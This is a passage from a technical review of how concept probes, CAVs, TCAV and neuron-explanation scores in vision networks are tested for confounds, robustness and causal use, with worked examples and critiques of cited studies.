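Both networks lost about 20 points in total. The first lost 14 of those points even when the background came from the right class, and the second lost 6. Pasting itself can therefore account for a minor part of the drop or most of it, even in networks with the same design.

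The scene itself also affects accuracy. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto about 260 backgrounds and ranked each combination by how different the object was from the one originally in the scene. Every image compared contains a pasted object, so pasting itself should lower accuracy by about the same amount throughout. Across 35 models, accuracy was still 9 to 19 points lower for the most dissimilar combinations than for the most similar. The average drop was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after they adjusted for the object's placement and size and for the general difficulty of each background and cut-out. The trend hardly changed when they also adjusted for how visible the edges were.

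Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues didn't test backgrounds from the same class, so we can't say how much of the 28-point fall comes from confounds. Some of the fall could also come from the probe's threshold. If pasting pushed the probe's output for every horse just below the threshold, accuracy would fall to about 0.5 even if horses still scored higher than everything else. Reporting AUC as well would reveal this.

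### Attribution inside the object and robustness to changes

The second check asks whether a probe's evidence for the object comes from the place where the object is. A linear probe's output is a sum over positions in the layer's grid. Each position contributes its activations multiplied by their weights, plus an equal share of the probe's constant. The segmentation score is

positive contributions inside the object's mask / all positive contributions

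averaged over the images. If a grid had four positions with contributions of 3, 1, 2 and -2, and the horse covered the first two, the score would be 4/6, or 0.67.

The standard probe scored only 0.16. If contributions were spread evenly over the image, the score would equal the fraction of the image that the object covers, so 0.16 is good for a small object and poor for one that fills half the frame. Even a high score doesn't rule out confounds, because in such a late layer the activations at each position depend on a large part of the image. A contribution from inside the horse's outline may still reflect the pasture around it.

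Maps of these contributions can reveal unexpected confounds. For "building", the standard probe often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly to detect sky. Probes that used the same weights at every position did this much less.

The third check measures whether the probe's output stays stable when the image changes but the object remains. If Δz is the resulting change in the activations and v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the robustness score is

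R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

A score of 1 means the activations never change along the probe's direction, and a score of 0 means they change only along it. The standard probe scored 0.99 when the researchers flipped the images, 0.98 when they added noise or removed the colour, and 0.94 when they replaced the background.

Even when these scores are near 1, they aren't evidence of a good match. With 100,000 activations, nearly all pairs of directions are almost at right angles, so a random direction would score about 0.997 on average even though it detects nothing. The score can still show that one probe is more sensitive than another to a new background. Dividing the change in the probe's output by the usual gap between images with and without the object would be more informative.

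### A probe's weights and a concept's pattern

The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction in which the activations move when the concept appears. Suppose neuron 1 responds to tails and to bright light, while neuron 2 responds only to bright light, which is unrelated to tails:

neuron 1 = tail + light

neuron 2 = light

The best probe subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1 to cancel the effect of the light, so its weights are (1, −1). But when a tail appears, neuron 1 rises by 1 and neuron 2 doesn't change, so the concept's pattern is (1, 0).

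Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, use such a pattern as the concept's direction and call it a Pattern-CAV. Its entry for neuron j is

covariance(aⱼ, c) / variance(c)

where aⱼ is the neuron's activation. For yes-or-no labels, this is the neuron's mean activation difference between images with and without the concept. If we first standardise the neuron and the concept scores, it becomes their Pearson correlation. A search for the best single neuron therefore compares entries of the pattern, whereas a regression score depends on the weights.

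Pahde and colleagues tested which direction is closer to the true one by using images in which they could add or change the concept themselves, for example by adding a timestamp to a photograph of a skin lesion. The resulting change in the activations gave them the true direction. The pattern was closer to this direction than a classifier's weights were in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, on all three datasets they tested. The weights were better at separating images with and without the concept, and Pahde and colleagues say they may be the better choice for that purpose.

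Averaging cancels the light in this example only because light is unrelated to tails. In the 1,000 photographs above, pasture appears in 80 per cent of those with a horse and 5 per cent of those without. If horses and pasture each add a fixed pattern to the activations, then

difference between the averages = horse pattern + 0.75 × pasture pattern

Regressing the activations on both labels would recover the horse pattern alone. Directions from classifiers can mix concepts in the same way. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports similar directions for "beard" and "necktie", which often occur together in photographs of men, and then adjusts the directions to be orthogonal. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends choosing examples with and without the concept from the same class, so that the class's other features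 don't differ between them. For horses, one could similarly compare pastures with and without a horse.

### How the types of probe compare

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared mean-difference probes (Pattern-CAVs) with classifiers and with segmentation probes, which they trained to predict the object's mask from the contributions at each position. A mixed probe averages the directions of the classifier and the segmentation probe. Pooled versions use one weight per channel for the whole image instead of one at each position, so they have 1/49 as many weights on a seven-by-seven grid.

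| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Attribution inside mask | Robustness, new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Mixed | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Pooled classifier | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Pooled mean difference | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.913 |
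| Pooled segmentation | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Pooled mixed | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 | 0.968 |

All the probes were tested on the same kind of pasted images, so the differences between them are more informative than any one probe's drop in accuracy. The mean difference does worst on new backgrounds, as expected if it includes part of the pasture pattern. The segmentation probes do best there, but they are the least accurate on normal images, and even the pooled one reaches only 0.61 on new backgrounds. Pooling is the easiest improvement, because it requires no masks and raises the accuracy of every type of probe on both kinds of image.

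More training images help classifiers but not mean differences. A few images of horses on beaches can change a classifier's weights considerably, because they show that pasture is an unreliable sign of a horse, but they hardly move an average. If a layer contains a good horse feature, a classifier trained on enough varied images should give it more weight than pasture. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) gives some support for this. In its tests with known concepts, probes worked consistently well when the correlation between pairs of concepts in the training data was at most 0.5, and became worse above that.

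### What patches solve

Cutting images into patches weakens many confounds, because a photograph of a horse on pasture then also yields patches of pasture without a horse. Suppose we cut each of the 1,000 photographs into 16 patches. Each horse covers four patches, and grass appears in ten patches of every pasture photograph, including two of the horse patches if there is a horse. Across all 16,000 patches, the correlation between "horse" and "grass" is only 0.19, compared with 0.75 between "horse" and "pasture" for whole photographs. A unit that responds only to grass would therefore correlate only weakly with "horse".

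Cropping only works fully if the network processes each patch separately, since a vision transformer mixes information between patches. Even then, cropping doesn't separate an object from what touches it. Patches with hooves usually also contain grass, and a saddle may appear only on a horse's back. A tail patch often contains the edge between feathers and sky, and the tail shares its colour with the rest of the bird. Smaller patches would remove some of this context but also make the object harder to recognise. The pink square in the earlier experiment was an easier case because it appeared in random positions, so it had no regular neighbours.

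Masks can show how much background remains. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) extracted concepts from patches of Waterbirds images, where water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. For the water bird class, one concept captured features of the birds and another captured sea backgrounds. The paper treats a concept as background if at least 85 per cent of the pixels in its most active patches lie outside the bird. That rule would miss a concept for the boundary between bird and water, because about half the pixels in its patches would belong to the bird.

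A confound in the images doesn't always affect the network. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) planned to use Waterbirds to test methods for removing spurious correlations, but dropped the test because the three vision models it examined, including DINOv2, didn't seem to pick up the link between bird and background.

### The choice of concept dataset

The strength of a confound depends on the images, so the same network can give different results with different concept datasets. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* with a ResNet18 trained to classify scenes. They looked for concepts in it using two parts of Broden: 19,733 images from ADE20K and 10,103 from Pascal.

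Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the dataset. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. One reason may be that some concepts are much more common in one dataset than in the other. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20K images.

For each of 32 concepts, they also trained one concept activation vector on each dataset. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20K and 0.88 on Pascal, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The two vectors may still respond to the same things, because when neurons are correlated, probes with quite different weights can give similar outputs. Even two halves of ADE20K might produce rather dissimilar vectors. Training a probe on one dataset and scoring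 it on the other would be a more direct test.

Rane and colleagues later varied only the correlation between a concept and a confound. They took a skin-cancer classifier whose training images did not include a certain artefact, the view through a microscope lens. They then added the artefact to test images so that its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. A linear probe's score for the artefact rose with the correlation, to as much as 12 per cent of the total over 18 concepts and classes. The artefact's score under ICON, which controls for the diagnosis, stayed below 1 per cent in the last two layers. The network did not change, so the rise in the probe's score came from the test data, probably because the network's features for melanoma predicted the artefact better as the correlation rose.

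Some recent work measures how much a match depends on the particular sample of images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on the sampling error of several scores. For accuracy with n images and k candidate concepts, the error is, with 95 per cent probability, at most

√[ln(2k / 0.05) / (2n)]

for all the concepts at once. With 10,000 images and 1,000 concepts, this is 2.3 percentage points. They also resample the images to produce a set of plausible concepts for each unit instead of a single name.

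These guarantees assume that the images are a random sample of those that matter. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to represent a clouded lung but actually responds to a hospital's markings. If the clouding and the markings appear together in the whole population of X-rays, they will also appear together in nearly every resample, and the wrong name will look stable.

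Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a concept dataset that resembles the network's training images. This makes the score relevant to the images the network normally handles, but it also preserves the confounds in the training images. If nearly all the training horses stood on pasture, a similar dataset can hardly distinguish a unit that responds to horses from one that responds to pasture. A second test set, with horses in other places and pastures without horses, would distinguish them, and it could use real photographs instead of pasted-together images.

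## Does a high score show that the network uses the concept?

If a probe detects horses as reliably on beaches as on pasture, and doesn't detect them in empty fields, the layer contains the concept in linearly readable form. But the rest of the network may not use it. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, and the classifier after it outputs "class A" if neuron 1 is more active than neuron 2, and "class B" otherwise. If a concept raises both activations by the same amount, a probe can read it from their sum, perhaps perfectly. But the concept doesn't affect the classifier's output, which depends only on the difference between the activations. Pahde and colleagues built a toy example of this kind.

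Trained networks probably contain a lot of unused information, because the image contains it and a layer doesn't have to discard everything the answer doesn't need. Parts of speech could be read even from ELMo's random layers, which had never been trained to use them. A low score doesn't prove that a concept is unused either, since a network can use a concept that it codes non-linearly. To learn whether the answer depends on the concept, researchers have to change the activations, calculate how changing them would affect the answer, or test the system on problems that it can only solve with the concept.

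### TCAV and the sensitivity of the answer

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a widely used measure of this kind, called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether stripes matter to the answer "zebra", they take the CAV from a linear classifier trained on striped things and random images, and scale it to length 1 to get a direction v. For each photograph of a zebra, they then calculate how the network's score for "zebra", h, would change if the activations a moved a tiny distance ε in that direction:

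S = [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε, for ε close to zero

This is the directional derivative, the sum over neurons of the gradient of h times v. With two neurons, a gradient of (2, −1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is above zero. A TCAV score near 1 means that moving towards the concept nearly always raises the class score, a score near 0 means that it nearly always lowers it, and 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

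The TCAV score is the fraction of photographs on which S is positive, so the size of S doesn't affect it. A concept that raises the zebra score by a trivial amount on every photograph gets a TCAV score of 1, while one that raises it greatly on 60 per cent of them and lowers it slightly on the rest gets 0.6. Kim and colleagues chose the fraction because it is easy to interpret, and they note that one could use the sizes instead.

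Even a random set of images produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, with different random images as the negative examples, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a misleadingly high score for "dotted" in zebras. But with so many runs, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 would easily pass the test.

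They also compared TCAV with an approximate ground truth. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. When the captions are always right, the caption and the object predict the class equally well, so a correlation with the class can't show which one a network relies on. They therefore tested the networks on pictures without captions, where accuracy should fall if a network had relied on the caption. For cabs, accuracy and the TCAV score for the object stayed high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable.

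### What a misaligned direction does to TCAV

A small error in the concept's direction can make the TCAV score wrong. In the toy classifier above, the gradient of the score for class A is (1, −1) on every image. The concept's true direction is (1, 1), so S is zero and the concept has no influence. Now suppose the probe's weights tilt slightly, to (1.1, 0.9), because this cancels some unrelated variation in the images. Before scaling, S becomes 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 on every image, and the TCAV score is 1. If the weights tilt the other way, the TCAV score is 0. A concept that the network ignores can therefore get the highest or lowest possible score. Retraining the probe with new random images won't reveal the mistake if the weights tilt the same way each time.

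Pahde and colleagues found that the pattern of mean activation differences kept the right direction in this toy case, while the sensitivity given by a classifier's weights depended on the angle of the unrelated variation. They then used artificial pictures of ten bird classes. One part, such as the beak or the wings, defined each class, and the other parts varied at random, so the networks had to use the defining part. A correct TCAV score should therefore be far from 0.5. In a VGG16 and an EfficientNet-B0, using the pattern as the direction gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible. Using classifier weights gave less extreme scores, and on some pictures in the VGG16 the wings appeared to count against the class they define. In a ResNet18, every type of direction gave the extreme score.

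The pattern can still mislead when two concepts appear together. In the horse photographs from the previous section, the horse pattern also contained part of the pasture pattern. If a network used only pasture, moving its activations in this direction would still raise its score, and TCAV would wrongly indicate that the network used the horse concept. The probes that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained without any examples of the concept could mislead in the same way.

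*Concept activation vectors* (2025) warns that the TCAV score may also depend strongly on the "rather arbitrary" choice of images without the concept, and on how the direction is computed. *α-TCAV* (2026) therefore treats the direction as random, which makes the TCAV score random as well.

A gradient also measures only the effect of very small changes. If a class score has levelled off, a tiny step may have almost no effect even though removing the concept would change the answer. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) instead moves the activations by a finite amount and measures the change in the output, to account for this non-linearity.

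### Concept importance in RSVC

Using RSVC, Kondapaneni and colleagues found concepts in one network that another network predicted poorly. This difference may have no practical consequence if the first network hardly relies on those concepts, so they measured each concept's importance with concept integrated gradients.

This method sets a patch's ten concept amounts to zero, then raises them together to their actual values in 30 steps. At each step, it rebuilds the activations from the patterns, runs them through the network's head (the part after the chosen layer), and calculates the gradient of the class output with respect to each amount, which measures how strongly the output depends on that amount. A concept's contribution is its average gradient over the steps multiplied by its actual amount.

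Averaging the gradients helps when the probability has levelled off. Suppose the network already gives "blue jay" a probability of 0.99 on a patch with a tail. A little more tail can hardly raise that probability, so the gradient there is close to zero, even though the tail may be why the probability is so high. The average also includes the gradients from earlier steps, where the probability was still rising, so it reflects the tail's contribution.

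Kondapaneni and colleagues made four comparisons between networks. In all but DINO against MAE, they found several concepts of medium or high importance in one network that the other predicted poorly or only moderately well. ResNets also had many poorly matched concepts that contributed little to their decisions. An average similarity score would count these as heavily as the important ones.

### The replacement test

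Importance shows how much a network relies on its own concept. The replacement test shows what happens to its output when the other network's version of that concept takes its place. For network 1's "tail" concept, it works as follows:

1. Copy network 1's table of concept amounts, U₁, and replace only the tail column with the amounts that the regression predicts from network 2's activations.
2. Multiply the altered table by network 1's patterns, W₁, to rebuild the activations.
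3. Run these activations through network 1's head to get its class scores and its answer for each patch.
4. Repeat the first three steps with the tail amounts predicted from network 1's own activations, and compare the two results.

The last step provides a baseline, as the same-model similarity (SMCS) did for the regression scores. Comparing with the original amounts instead would attribute to network 2 errors that any such regression makes.

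Kondapaneni and colleagues compare the results by measuring the distance between the two sets of rebuilt activations, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs, and the share of patches on which the two answers match. The divergence is zero when the class probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

In an invented example, network 1's activations predict a tail amount of 2.0 for a patch, and network 2's predict 0.5. The tail pattern has a length of 4, and each unit of it raises the score for "blue jay" by 2. The only other class is "magpie", and without any tail the patch would score 2 points lower for "blue jay" than for "magpie".

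| | Baseline | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted amount of tail | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Blue jay score minus magpie score | 2 | -1 |
| Probability of "blue jay" | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Answer | Blue jay | Magpie |

The activations differ by 1.5 × 4 = 6. If the rest of the patch had favoured the blue jay by 2 points instead, the answer would have stayed the same and only the probabilities would have changed, which is why the test records both.

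As the match became worse, the distance between the activations grew. This is nearly guaranteed, because the two sets of activations differ only in one column, and their distance on each patch is the gap between the two predicted amounts multiplied by the length of the pattern. A worse match went with a larger divergence in the output for important concepts, but made no difference to the output for unimportant ones. The agreement between the answers depended on both similarity and importance. These trends roughly held for all four pairs of networks.

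Part of this result is also expected. Only a linear step follows the second-to-last layer of a ResNet. If a pattern has almost no weight in that step, the concept gets a low importance, and replacing it barely changes the output, however wrong the new amounts are. The result is therefore more a confirmation that the two calculations agree than a new finding about networks. The test is more useful for finding which mismatches matter.

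ResNet-50's barbell concept matters to its decisions, although the small vision transformer predicted the concept poorly. The two networks have similar accuracy on ImageNet (79.8 and 81.3 per cent), so the transformer may well recognise barbells in another way. Kondapaneni and colleagues give no separate replacement result for the barbell concept, but they do for the transformer's mixed-fruit concept in the strawberry class. That concept is among the worst-matched of those whose replacement meaningfully changed the output.

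The test acts on activations rebuilt from ten patterns rather than on the network's real activations, so it is affected by whatever the factorisation left out or merged. If the head relies on something outside the ten patterns, no replacement can reveal it. A useful check would be to run the head on both the real and the rebuilt activations and count how often the answers agree. Replacing one concept at a time can also underestimate its role. If "tail" and "blue feathers" are each enough for the answer "blue jay", replacing either one changes little, though the network may be using both. A large effect shows that network 1 uses its concept, but we learn little from it about network 2, which could contain the same concept in a form that a sparse linear regression misses.

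### Representation and use in the game of Hex

In their chess study, McGrath and colleagues relied on probes to find out what AlphaZero's network represents. Lovering and colleagues combined probes with tests of play in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to build a chain of pieces between two opposite sides. They studied nine patterns that human players learn. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

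For each pattern, they made about 2,500 boards and trained linear probes on every layer to tell whether the pattern was present. They also made 100 boards on which the pattern decided the game. On a bridge board, for example, the opponent has filled one of the two cells and is about to win, so AlphaZero must take the other or lose. They ran both tests on 21 versions of the program saved at different stages of training.

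By the end of training, the program used all seven helpful patterns to win, and the probes could detect them. The remaining two patterns mark cells that are not worth filling, such as cells that can't affect the result. The probes did less well on these, and the program still wasted moves on such cells in about a quarter of the tests. It may still have recognised the patterns, because AlphaZero's training gives no extra reward for winning quickly, so a wasted move in a won game isn't penalised.

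The program's play began to improve before the probes did, about halfway through training, and both levelled off near the end. The program could use a pattern before the network represented it because AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and judges positions, with a search, which tries out sequences of moves. The search found the right replies first and overrode the network's suggestions. Because training teaches the network to imitate the search's choices, the patterns later appeared in the network too. A test of the whole program's behaviour therefore can't show what the network alone is using. Lovering and colleagues tested the network's own suggestions, which passed later than the search did.

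They did not alter the activations, and they say they can't show that failing to recognise a pattern leads to mistakes in play. The program could also pass all of their test boards by learning to interrupt any chain that is about to win, although its pass rates differ somewhat between patterns, which suggests that the pattern matters too. A more direct test would be to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the network stops answering bridge attacks.

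### Selectivity and causal effect in CLIP

The measures so far mostly concern directions and extracted patterns. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis, scored ten single channels of a CLIP image network on four properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Selectivity** is high if the channel is more active on images with the concept than on others. If both sets of activations follow bell curves of equal width, it equals the AUC.
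- **Causal effect** measures how far the network's final output, a list of 640 numbers, moves when the channel is set to zero or doubled on images of the concept.
- **Robustness** is high if the channel's activation stays about the same when noise, shuffling or small adversarial changes alter the image, counting only images that people still recognise.
- **Human consistency** is the share of the channel's strongly activating images of the concept, including artificial ones made to activate it, in which people recognised the concept.

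Bocini averages the four into a single score. The table shows five of the ten channels.

| Concept | Selectivity | Causal effect | Robustness | Human consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion model | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Fire | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Puppies | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Mushrooms | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.78 |

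The causal effect is 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the average shift in the output relative to the output's length. A value of 0.31 means a shift of about 37 per cent, and 0.08 means a shift of about 9 per cent. Among channels with almost perfect selectivity, the largest effect was about four times the smallest.

The correlation of only 0.11 between selectivity and causal effect is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Bocini had chosen the channels for their high selectivity, and all ten scored between 0.999 and 1, so selectivity barely varied. Ten channels are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely, since the 95 per cent interval would run from about -0.56 to 0.69. A fair comparison would include channels with weak and moderate selectivity.

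The thesis reports its causal results inconsistently. According to one caption, the Arabic channel has no causal effect, although its score of 0.21 is above the average. The text also reports a strong trade-off between causal effect and robustness, with a rank correlation of -0.76, but the published scores for the ten channels give a correlation of about 0.02.

The causal score measures how far the output moves but not in which direction. Switching off any very active channel may shift the output considerably, whatever the channel represents. CLIP places images and text in the same space, so one could check whether switching off the mushroom channel makes pictures of mushrooms less similar to the word "mushroom" in particular, and compare this with the effect of switching off other equally active channels.

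### The case for purely observational scores

Defenders of scores based only on activations can reply that describing what makes a unit respond is a goal in itself. A pathologist can use a regression that predicts well on held-out data to learn at which layer the size of cell nuclei becomes readable from the activations. Someone who wants to use a unit to find pictures of horses needs it to respond to horses, regardless of how the network uses it.

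Interventions also need a description of what activates the unit. Zeroing the mushroom channel shows that it affects the output, but only the channel's activations across many images show that it has anything to do with mushrooms. An intervention can also miss a unit that the network does use, if another unit takes over when the first is switched off. Lovering and colleagues call representational and behavioural tests complementary, since representational tests can show where in a network a concept is and behavioural tests can show whether the program can use it.

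The concept a unit responds to may differ from the concept it affects. If a unit responds to saddles and raises the score for "horse", its activations should correlate more strongly with "saddle" labels than with "horse" labels, but an intervention on the unit would show an effect on "horse". Both descriptions of the unit are correct. Correlation is the right test of what the unit responds to, but an engineer who wants to stop an image generator from drawing horses needs evidence of what the unit affects.
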